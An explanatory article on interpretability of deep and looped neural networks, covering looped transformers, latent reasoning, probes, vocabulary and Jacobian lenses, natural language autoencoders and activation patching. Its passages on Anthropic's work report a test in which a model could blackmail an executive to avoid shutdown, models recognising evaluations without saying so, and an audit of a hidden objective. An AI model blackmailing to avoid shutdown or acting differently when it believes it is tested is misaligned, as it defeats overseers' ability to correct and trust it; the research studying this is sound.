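# Interpretability and controllability of deep, layered and recursive neural networks

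## Layers, residual connections and loops

Interpretability is the study of which quantities a neural network computes on the way to its output and which of them affect that output. Controllability is the extent to which chosen interventions can bring a network to a desired state or output. Both get harder as networks get deeper, with more stages of computation between input and output. The difficulty takes another form in looped networks, which run the same stages repeatedly. Researchers have built looped networks since at least 2018, but the technique drew wide notice only in September 2026, when the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, points out that OpenAI has not confirmed the report.

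### What a layer does

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable constants called weights. Training sets the weights through many small changes, each meant to reduce the network's error on some examples, and after training they stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the calculation produces for a particular input. A layer is one stage of the calculation. It multiplies a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Without the nonlinear function, any number of layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication.

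Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses a look-up table, the embedding, to turn each token into a vector. The vectors then go through a series of blocks, which many papers call layers. Each block has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it scores how well the token's vector matches the vectors of earlier tokens and mixes in content from them in proportion to the scores. The MLP then works on each position separately, using a few weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them.

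Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to that vector:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

Here x(l) is the state after step l, and f is either attention or the MLP. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) write a whole block as two such additions. Without the rescaling steps, these are X̂ = X + Attn(X) and then X′ = X̂ + MLP(X̂). The running vector is the residual stream. Its final state is the original embedding plus everything the attention and MLP parts added, so a state from the middle of the network is a partial sum of the same terms. This gives some reason to hope that the same tools can read both states.

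The sum is exact only in some models. Transformers normalize vectors, meaning they rescale them to control their size. If a model rescales the stream itself, and not just the copy that enters attention or the MLP, the stream is no longer a simple sum. Blayney and colleagues report that Huginn and Ouro, two looped models used in much of the research, rescale the stream.

After the last block, an output layer scores the final vector against every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

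Interpreting such a network means describing its computation in a way that predicts the effects of interventions. Suppose someone claims that the state after layer 12 encodes which country a question is about, and that later layers use this to find the capital. Then replacing the part of the state that represents France with the part that represents Japan should change the answer from Paris to Tokyo. A description can fit the activations well and still fail this test, because networks also carry information that they never use. Controlling a network means choosing an intervention on its input, activations, weights or architecture to get a particular result. This is possible with little understanding. For example, developers routinely change a model's manner by training it further, without knowing which computations the training altered.

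Researchers usually describe a network in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. In superposition, a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than the space has dimensions, which makes the features harder to read.

### Recurrence along a text, over a tree and in depth

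"Recurrent" and "recursive" have carried three meanings in this field, and the names of models do not always make clear which one applies.

A classic recurrent network processes a sequence one token at a time, combining each token with a hidden state from the previous step and using the same weights throughout. Because the steps have to happen in order, these networks are slow to train. Avoiding this was a large part of the transformer's appeal.

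A recursive network in the older sense works over a tree. Researchers in the early 2010s used such networks for parsing, with a tree that follows the grammar of the sentence. One function merges the vectors of two neighbouring words into a vector for the phrase they form, then merges that phrase with its neighbour, until a single vector represents the whole sentence.

In depth recurrence, a network applies the same layers repeatedly to their own output. Each pass revises the vectors at all positions in parallel, rather than moving through the text in order. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) describes this as recurrence over "consecutive revisions of the vector representations of each position". Recent papers call it looping, recurrent depth or recursion almost interchangeably. The Tiny Recursive Model of 2025, for instance, is recursive in this sense and does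 not use trees.

### Inside a looped transformer

Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained with 3.5 billion parameters, shows the parts separately. It produces a token in four steps:

1. The opening layers, or prelude, turn the input tokens x into vectors: e = P(x).
2. The model fills a starting state s(0) with random numbers.
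3. The repeated block takes the current state together with e and returns the next state: s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i from 1 to the chosen number of passes r.
4. The closing layers, or coda, turn the last state into probabilities for the next token: p = C(s(r)).

The e in step 3 is the input injection. At every pass, the model joins s and e into one vector of double width, and a learned matrix maps this back to normal width before the block's layers run. Without injection, the loop would have to preserve the question in the same state it keeps overwriting. Geiping and colleagues took the injection and the random start from earlier work, which found that they steady the recurrence and help it reach the same end state from any starting point. Adding e to s worked equally well in their smaller models, but joining them worked best at scale.

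During training, the number of passes varied at random from one sequence to the next to make the model work at many depths, so users can choose the number at run time. When Huginn writes out its working, it solves none or almost none of the school-level word problems in the GSM8K test with one pass, and roughly 35 or 42 percent with 32 passes, depending on how strictly answers are matched. Its one-pass scores on hard tasks barely changed between an early checkpoint and the end of training. Geiping and colleagues conclude that the later improvement came entirely from the iterations of the block. An explanation of how Huginn does arithmetic therefore has to cover those iterations.

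*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, which has no prelude and no input injection. The embeddings enter the full stack of layers, and the stack's output goes back in at the bottom. Ouro's training also differs from Huginn's, which matters for reading its states. The output layer makes a prediction after every pass, and each of these predictions contributes to the training error, whereas Huginn's training error includes only the prediction after the last pass.

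### Counting depth

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the effective depth of a looped model as

L_eff = L_fixed + T × L_loop

where L_fixed is the number of layers that run once, L_loop the number in the repeated block, and T the loop count. Each execution of a layer is a virtual layer. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the larger Ouro model after further training on reasoning examples, loops all of its 48 layers four times, so it has 0 + 4 × 48 = 192 virtual layers. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model of July 2026 that Raschka describes, runs 22 layers twice.

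| Model | Layers that run once | Layers in the loop | Loop count | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 0 | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Huginn | 4 | 4 | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 192 |

Ouro also has an exit gate, a small add-on that estimates after each pass the probability that the model should stop there. In principle, this lets the depth vary by token, but the count of 192 usually still applies. The released code computes every pass before selecting one, as Raschka notes, and the software that Wang and colleagues used for their tests does not support the gate.

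Looping saves memory for weights but little else. Running a stack of 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 separate layers. It also takes as much memory to store the attention data of earlier tokens, since the states differ on the second pass. Comparing models by parameter count therefore understates how much computation looped models use. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro-2.6B matches ordinary transformers of 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks, but its four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as a 10-billion-parameter model. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, used nearly as much computation in training as an ordinary model of 32 billion would.

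Repeating a layer seems to improve reasoning roughly as much as adding a new one. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes models with 4 layers looped up to 12 times, giving up to 48 virtual layers. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of depth D in both looped and ordinary models (Acc = α log D + β). On a set of elementary reasoning tasks, the slope α was 1.19 times as large for loops as for distinct layers.

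Having fewer weights to explain does not necessarily make a looped model easier to understand. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) proves that any ordinary deep network has an exact equivalent that applies one set of weights at every layer, with the same depth and a wider state. The wide state has a slot for each layer of the original, and every pass computes all the layers at once and shifts the results along by one slot. The same weights can therefore perform quite different computations on different passes. Whether trained models behave this way is an empirical question. The construction uses sparse matrices that the paper's own models do not have.

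Sharing weights across loops changes what an intervention affects. *Mimir* (2026), which presents a looped language model, points out that one update to a module's weights alters the output through every application of that module. An edit to a weight in Ouro-2.6B therefore takes effect at four depths, whereas a change to an activation enters at one virtual layer and carries forward into all later passes.

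### From the Universal Transformer to Parcae

The Universal Transformer of July 2018 repeated a single block, with two additions that return in later designs. At each step, the model added a signal encoding the step number to the state, so the shared weights could act differently on different passes. A halting mechanism let each position in the text stop after a different number of steps. On question-answering tasks about short stories, the average number of steps rose from 2.3 when the answer depended on one fact to 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three, with a wide spread around each average. Dehghani and colleagues took this as a sign that the model adjusts its computation to the difficulty of the problem.

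Deep equilibrium models, which followed in 2019, are equivalent to applying a layer infinitely many times. If repeated passes converge to a state that a further pass leaves unchanged (a fixed point), the model can solve for that state directly. *On the Theory of Implicit Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the model does this with a root-finding procedure instead of running layer after layer. Researchers therefore have no definite sequence of intermediate layers to inspect, only the solver's steps and the solution they reach.

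Looping reached fairly large language models in 2025. Huginn appeared in February, trained on 800 billion tokens, and Ouro in October, trained on 7.7 trillion. Training such models can be unstable. Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight passes, but the training error jumped and the gradients oscillated, so they cut the number to four. They then made the 48-layer, 2.6-billion-parameter version by duplicating the 24 layers they had already trained.

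Prairie, Novack and colleagues addressed this instability in *Parcae* (April 2026). They treated the loop as a dynamical system and traced the instability to the matrices that carry the old state and the injected input into the next pass. In earlier designs, these matrices could let the state grow without limit. Parcae constrains the matrix that acts on the old state so that multiplying by it always shrinks that state. At 1.3 billion parameters, the model reached up to 87.5 percent of the quality of a transformer twice its size.

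A separate branch of research builds very small networks for puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) couples two recurrent modules in a network of 27 million parameters. The low-level module updates its state at every step, while the high-level module updates once every T steps, using the low-level module's latest state. Each high-level update gives the low-level module a new problem to solve. After training on about 1,000 examples, the model solved hard Sudoku puzzles almost perfectly and scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, which tests whether a solver can infer a rule from a few coloured grids.

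In *Less is More* (October 2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the two modules with one two-layer network of 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model, which scored 45 percent. The model still keeps two states. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), the shared network f first refines the low-level state several times, z_L ← f(z_L, z_H + embed(x)), and then the high-level state, z_H ← f(z_H, z_L). Since one network does both jobs better, the two modules' labels should be read with caution. "Planning" and "detailed computation" describe what the designers intended the modules to do, which doesn't establish what the trained weights do. The two-module design has since been applied to language. Mimir, from August 2026, has 1.38 billion parameters excluding embeddings and runs its low-level module three times before each of two high-level runs.

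### Coconut and the latent chain of thought

Reasoning models already have a loop of sorts, because they write a chain of thought before the answer and each token becomes input for the next. But a token can carry little information from one step to the next, at most 16 bits with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens such as Ouro's (not counting what attention retrieves from earlier positions). An observer can also read every token in the chain of thought.

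Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", widens that connection. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced the method in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). The model switches between two modes. In language mode, it writes tokens as usual. In latent mode, it doesn't choose a token, and its last hidden state, the vector that would normally go to the output layer, becomes the input embedding at the next position. Special markers show where latent mode begins and ends.

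Training starts from written solutions and replaces their steps in stages. At stage k, continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps, with a fixed number of thoughts per step, and the model learns to predict only the remaining text. This objective does not require a continuous thought to encode the sentence it replaced. Hao and colleagues regard that as an advantage, since the model may find a better representation than language, but it also means there may be no way to translate the thoughts back into the deleted steps. An observer can still apply the output layer to a continuous thought and see which words receive the highest probabilities. From such tests, Hao and colleagues argue that a single thought can hold several candidate next steps at once. Their base model was GPT-2, a small, old model.

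Coconut and looped transformers both move reasoning out of the text. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) distinguishes computation that extends the sequence, as in Coconut, from computation that stays on the model's depth axis, as in looped transformers. Each continuous thought in Coconut has its own position, which later positions can attend to, so an observer can at least count the thoughts and locate each one. A looped transformer runs its extra passes before it emits each token, so the length of the text doesn't show how many passes it ran.

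## Reading a layer's state with probes and vocabulary lenses

A layer's state often holds thousands of unlabeled numbers, which researchers read mainly with probes and vocabulary lenses. A probe tests for a property the researcher has chosen in advance, such as the tense of a verb. A vocabulary lens turns the state into a ranked list of words, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a property first. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic added a tool that describes a state in whole sentences.

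### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers. It has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on a set of labelled inputs and save the activation h at one layer for each input.
2. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from h alone: p = softmax(Wh + b). W and b are the probe's own weights, and softmax turns its scores into probabilities that sum to one. The network's weights do not change.
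3. Measure the probe's accuracy on inputs held out from its training.
4. Repeat for every layer and plot accuracy against depth.

Fitting a linear classifier in this way is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Differences between layers therefore mostly reflect the activations rather than chance in training.

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and whose blocks add to a running state much as a transformer's do. A probe on the raw image was wrong 99 percent of the time. The error fell to 94 percent after the first block, 51 percent after the thirteenth and 31 percent after the sixteenth and last, with one slight rise along the way. Training directly pushed only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable, so the steady improvement in the layers before it was a by-product.

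A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the earlier layers that feed it, but it can make that information easier for a linear classifier to extract. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal digits, which contain the same information but in a form people can't quickly recognize as a lion. A failed probe therefore does not show that the information is missing. A successful probe also does not show that training put the information there, since in a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, untrained layers with random weights cut the probe error from 8 to 2 percent.

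Probes can also expose faults that a network's overall performance hides. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately excessive 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, but probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

Later layers may not use information that a probe can decode. The probe may also have learned to do the task on its own, using the state only as a copy of the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if a state preserves the whole input, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. For example, a probe that labels parts of speech might identify each word and memorize its usual label.

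Their control task measures this capacity to memorize. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, the same one wherever the word occurred. A language model has no reason to represent these labels, so the probe has to memorize which label goes with which word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018:

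| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes score almost the same on the real labels. But the large MLP does almost as well on random labels, so its 97.3 percent is weak evidence about ELMo. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that low selectivity leaves open whether the probe relied on the property or on something else. Low selectivity therefore does not prove that the property is absent.

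Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify from it. The same may be true of differences between layers in plots of accuracy against depth.

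*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks hardly resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so the best way to solve the task is to memorize each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48 percent on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. The selectivity calculation assumes that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe, but a state that identifies the word clearly makes memorizing easier. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how many bits are needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that extracts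 the labels only with great effort scores badly on this measure, and the probe's size doesn't need tuning.

A control can still work if it is designed to test for the specific shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one.

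Another way to stop a probe from memorizing is to give it very few inputs. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to at most k neurons from an MLP layer. With k = 1, the probe succeeds only if a single neuron tracks the feature. They tested over 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers tended to represent features such as particular word combinations in superposition, spread over neurons that also respond to many unrelated things. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader features, such as whether a text is Python code. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, though some features split into finer ones and others did not change.

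Even with these precautions, a probe can learn the wrong feature if its examples are poorly chosen. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a probe for whether a name belongs to a politician. If the other examples are all names of non-politicians, the probe may pick up a feature for political content in general. If they are random words, it may pick up a feature for people. Held-out examples from the same dataset share the flaw, so the probe can score well on them and still fail on other kinds of text.

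To find out whether the network uses a property, researchers have to intervene. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes erasing the property from the state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If a probe reads the property along a direction w of length 1, the simplest erasure subtracts the state's component in that direction:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

Other directions may encode the same property, so a common procedure, iterative nullspace projection, trains a new probe on the cleaned states, removes its direction too, and repeats until linear probes do no better than guessing. If the model then gets worse at its main task, such as predicting words, the property presumably mattered for that task.

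That inference holds only if the erasure removes nothing else. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, point out that iterative nullspace projection also makes random changes to the state, which could cause the drop in performance. They found mean projection and LEACE more precise. Mean projection removes the direction that separates the average states of the classes, while LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents a linear classifier from detecting the property. If behaviour stays the same after a clean erasure, the model may still use the property, because the state may also hold it in a nonlinear form or later layers may compute it again from what remains. Activation patching avoids erasure by replacing the state with one from another run.

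### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Probes find only what someone thought to label. The logit lens needs neither labels nor training. It takes the state h after some layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's own output layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

W_U is the output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and norm is the model's usual rescaling.

Suppose a model has two-dimensional states, a vocabulary of three words and no rescaling. Its output matrix gives "Paris" the vector (1, 0), "Rome" (0, 1) and "cheese" (−1, −1). A word's score is the dot product of its vector with the state. For the state (2, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and −3, so the lens ranks "Paris" first. Suppose also that an earlier layer holds the same content rotated by a quarter-turn, as (−1, 2), and that the later layers rotate it back. The lens skips those later layers, so it ranks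 "Rome" first for the early state.

| State | Paris | Rome | cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late state (2, 1) | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| Early state (−1, 2), read directly | 4.5% | 91% | 4.5% |
| Early state after rotation to (2, 1) | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |

Real models have the same problem because the output layer reads only the final state. An intermediate state has to suit the layers that follow it, but it doesn't have to use the output layer's coordinates. Late states are fairly similar to the final one because few additions to the residual stream remain, so the lens works best near the end. The lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, in an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The lens also failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM, another open model.

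The tuned lens adds a small translator for each layer, a matrix and an offset that convert the state before it enters the output layer. In the made-up model, the right matrix would undo the rotation. Training adjusts each translator so that its prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. These predictions have much lower perplexity than the logit lens's, meaning they assign higher probability to the actual text. The features that most affect the lens's output also affect the model's output, which suggests that the translators use some of the same information as the model.

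But a translator is trained to predict the model's final answer, and it can do so through correlation alone. If states that represent a spider often come before the answer "8", the translator may learn to output "8" several layers before the model computes it. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the output but less reliable for describing the current state.

### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

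In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported this problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the output, and they found even the plain logit lens more useful for inspecting the computation. Their own method, the Jacobian lens, is based on what a state causes the model to say. For each layer l, it uses the matrix

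J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

Each entry measures how strongly a small change in one coordinate of the state at layer l and position t would affect one coordinate of the final state at position t′ ≥ t. E is an average over positions and 1,000 prompts. Averaging separates what a state generally makes the model likely to say from how the model uses it in one particular text. The readout is softmax(W_U norm(J_l h)). Replacing J_l with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

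One test prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout at intermediate layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

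The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "spider" direction had worked only because it already contained some of "8". Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth, so the model seems to represent the spider before it works out the number of legs. Similarly, for the arithmetic prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout of Opus 4.5 showed 21 first, then 42, and finally 49.

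The researchers use the term J-space for the set of states that combine a few of these word directions, usually up to 25, each with a positive weight. The J-space part of the activations accounts for at most about 10 percent of their variance but has a large effect on reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers built probes for the unspoken concept without using the lens and split each probe into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, did so in 28 percent, and in 6 percent when the researchers also fixed the J-space part at its original values so that later layers could not write the new concept back into it. A probe direction can therefore consist largely of components that matter little to the task.

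Another experiment shows even more clearly that a model doesn't necessarily use information that can be decoded from it. The model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout for every task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when asked to name the language, and when asked about a famous author in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the word in the readout affected some computations and not others.

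Removing the ten most active word directions at each position, across a band of layers, gave a similar division. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step factual questions fell from near the maximum to almost zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly fell. Performance on school-level word problems also fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers interpret this to mean that the written steps hold some of the intermediate results the model would otherwise hold internally.

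They compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once, but take no position on whether the model has experiences. In a test where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the readout included "fake" and "fictional". Removing directions of this kind reduced how often Sonnet 4.5 called the situation a test, from 71 to 3 percent. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

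The basic lens has one direction per token, so it has none for concepts that need several tokens. In roughly the first third of the network, its readouts are mostly noise, which could mean that those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or that the lens fails there. One experiment without the lens supports the first explanation. When the researchers mixed the embeddings of two country names, the state followed the mixture smoothly in early layers but began to settle sharply on one country at about the depth where the readouts become coherent. Swaps of small numbers also worked poorly, so the model may compute with them outside the J-space or represent them differently from the number words. As the Spanish passage shows, well-practised behaviour can bypass the J-space entirely, so a clean readout cannot rule out a harmful habit. Nearly all the causal evidence comes from Anthropic's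 tests of its own models. *J-Space*, an outside explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces only a small example on an open model.

### Natural language autoencoders

Two months earlier, another Anthropic team had dropped the one-word limit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model as a pair. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word embedding and writes a short description of that activation. The reconstructor is trained to reproduce the original activation from the description alone. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

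Training minimizes the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

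Always guessing the average activation gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The finished pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good reconstruction does not guarantee that a person can understand the description, because the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text. During training, the descriptions also improved on five tests with known answers, although some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent.

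Editing the descriptions provides a causal test. Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a carrot with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description of its state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's state. When this change was strong enough, the new line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", but some completions were garbled, and the researchers put the success rate at roughly half. In another experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description of how the model would be scored made it choose odd numbers more often instead of even ones. The edit did not supply odd or even numbers as a replacement answer, so the effect did not come simply from promoting the inserted words.

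Claims about what a model has recognized without saying so are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 was treating a conversation as a test. They counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions contained such a sign. Two real coding sessions, or 4 percent, met this standard, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate also rose or fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being under evaluation. This supports comparisons between conditions, but a rate of 20 percent does not mean the model is 20 percent confident that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model stated openly, partly because 50 samples can miss a short remark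 in a long response.

The main weakness is that descriptions often contain false details about the input, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that did not. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such reference for claims about the model's computation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* adds that a description that is wrong about the text might, in principle, still be right about the computation. Another source of doubt is that, before its main training, the verbalizer learns from another Claude model's guesses about what a language model would be processing.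 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

For these reasons, they use the descriptions mainly to find hypotheses that other methods can test. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the response began. This led the team to training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. The method takes a lot of compute because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. The results also depend on the layer. In an audit of a model with a hidden objective, descriptions from just before the middle of the network revealed the objective, but those from two-thirds of the way through showed only some of the resulting biases. Each description covers one activation at one layer, and the method cannot currently show how the network combines information across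 layers to reach an answer.

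## Tracing a computation through the layers

Researchers study how a network gets from one state to the next by intervening partway through a run and measuring the effects. Activation patching changes the outputs of the network's own parts, such as attention heads and MLPs. Later methods first break the activations into features that people can label, then map how those features affect one another.

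### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which have the same structure but lead to different cities. If the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the Louvre prompt the corrupted one, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
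2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved value. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every activation of interest.

Researchers often measure the output as a difference between two logits, the scores that the output layer gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Here the measure is m = logit(Rome) − logit(Paris). The share of the difference that a patch restores is

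share = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Suppose m is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, a difference of 6. If patching the MLP in layer 5 raises m from −2 to 2.5, it restores 4.5 of that difference, or 75 percent. If patching the MLP in layer 9 raises m only to −1.4, it restores 10 percent.

The shares for different activations don't have to add up to 100 percent, because the clean activation of a late component already reflects the clean output of the components before it. Patching that one activation can therefore restore the answer even if earlier layers did most of the computation.

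Patching also reveals only what differs between the prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it finds components that distinguish the two people. It misses components that make the model answer with a country, because a country completes both prompts. A researcher could pair the Colosseum sentence with its Italian translation to find where the model represents the language of a prompt.

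The direction of the swap matters too. Moving clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Moving corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that takes input from A and B:

| How C works | Denoising one component at a time finds | Noising one component at a time finds |
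|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C |

If C needs both A and B, restoring A alone does not restore C, because B is still corrupted. If either input is enough, corrupting A alone does not disrupt C. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss most of a circuit.

Some early studies corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings, but slightly weaker noise sometimes let the model recover the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that the choice of metric and corruption method could lead to different interpretations. It recommends replacing words with similar ones instead of adding noise.

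### Path patching and attribution patching

An ordinary patch affects everything the model computes after it, so patching cannot distinguish some structures. Component A might affect the output only through component B, or it might affect the output directly while B strengthens the signal. Patching either component changes the output in both cases.

Path patching sends the changed activation to one chosen receiver and nowhere else. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced a version for attention heads. To test the path from head h to receiver R, a researcher proceeds as follows:

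1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with h's output from the other prompt, while holding every other attention head at its original output. The change can now reach R only through the residual stream and the MLPs. Record the input that R receives.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give that altered input to R alone, and compute everything after R as usual.

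In the example with A and B, the direct path from A to the output matters only if A does not work entirely through B.

Patching needs a separate run for each activation or path. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads, has only 144 heads, but it has about 32,000 connections if every link between heads and MLPs counts separately. Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate from calculus. If a is an activation in the corrupted run, then

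m_patched − m_corrupted ≈ (a_clean − a) · ∂m/∂a

The gradient ∂m/∂a measures how much m changes when each coordinate of a changes slightly. One backward pass, as used in training, computes this gradient for all activations at once. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for every activation in the model.

Suppose the layer-5 MLP output is (1, 0) in the corrupted run and (3, 1) in the clean run, and the gradient is (1.5, 1). The estimated change is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4, or 67 percent of the difference of 6, while the actual patch restored 75 percent. The error comes from the output curving between the two values. The estimate can fail completely where the gradient is zero. For example, if m measures how far the output has moved from that of the unpatched run, m is at its minimum in that run, so the gradient and all the estimates are zero.

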